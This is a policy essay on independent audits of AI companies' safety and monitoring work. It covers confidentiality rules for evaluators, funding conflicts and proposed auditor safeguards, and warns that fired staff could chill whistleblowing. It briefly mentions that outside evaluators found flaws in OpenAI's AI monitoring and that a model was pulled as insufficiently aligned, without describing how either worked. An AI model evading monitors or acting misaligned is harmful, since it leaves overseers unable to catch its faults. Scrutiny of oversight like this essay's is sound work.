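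Confidentiality is a better reason for caution. Evaluators inside a company could carry trade secrets to a rival, and a public list of weak safeguards would help attackers. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood staff had escorts during their work on OpenAI's monitoring and used company devices that never left the building. They agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. These precautions make sense for source code but are much harder to justify for response times, which reveal little about how to build a model. A company can also delay publishing the details of a fault until it has fixed the fault.

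Independence is the most serious problem, because the companies choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying its evaluator, Accenture, while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued against significant commercial ties of this kind in an open letter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide).

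Brundage and colleagues suggest mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, a waiting period for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and a body that audits the auditors. Some members of the group work for organizations that would gain business from such a system, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, but the safeguards are still sensible. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, as thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A body run by the companies would also have a conflict of interest unless outsiders controlled its rules for auditors.

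Even an independent evaluator depends on employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an evaluator who now hears no complaints at OpenAI has to consider that staff may be keeping quiet. Private interviews, with written protection for participants, would make employees' answers more credible.
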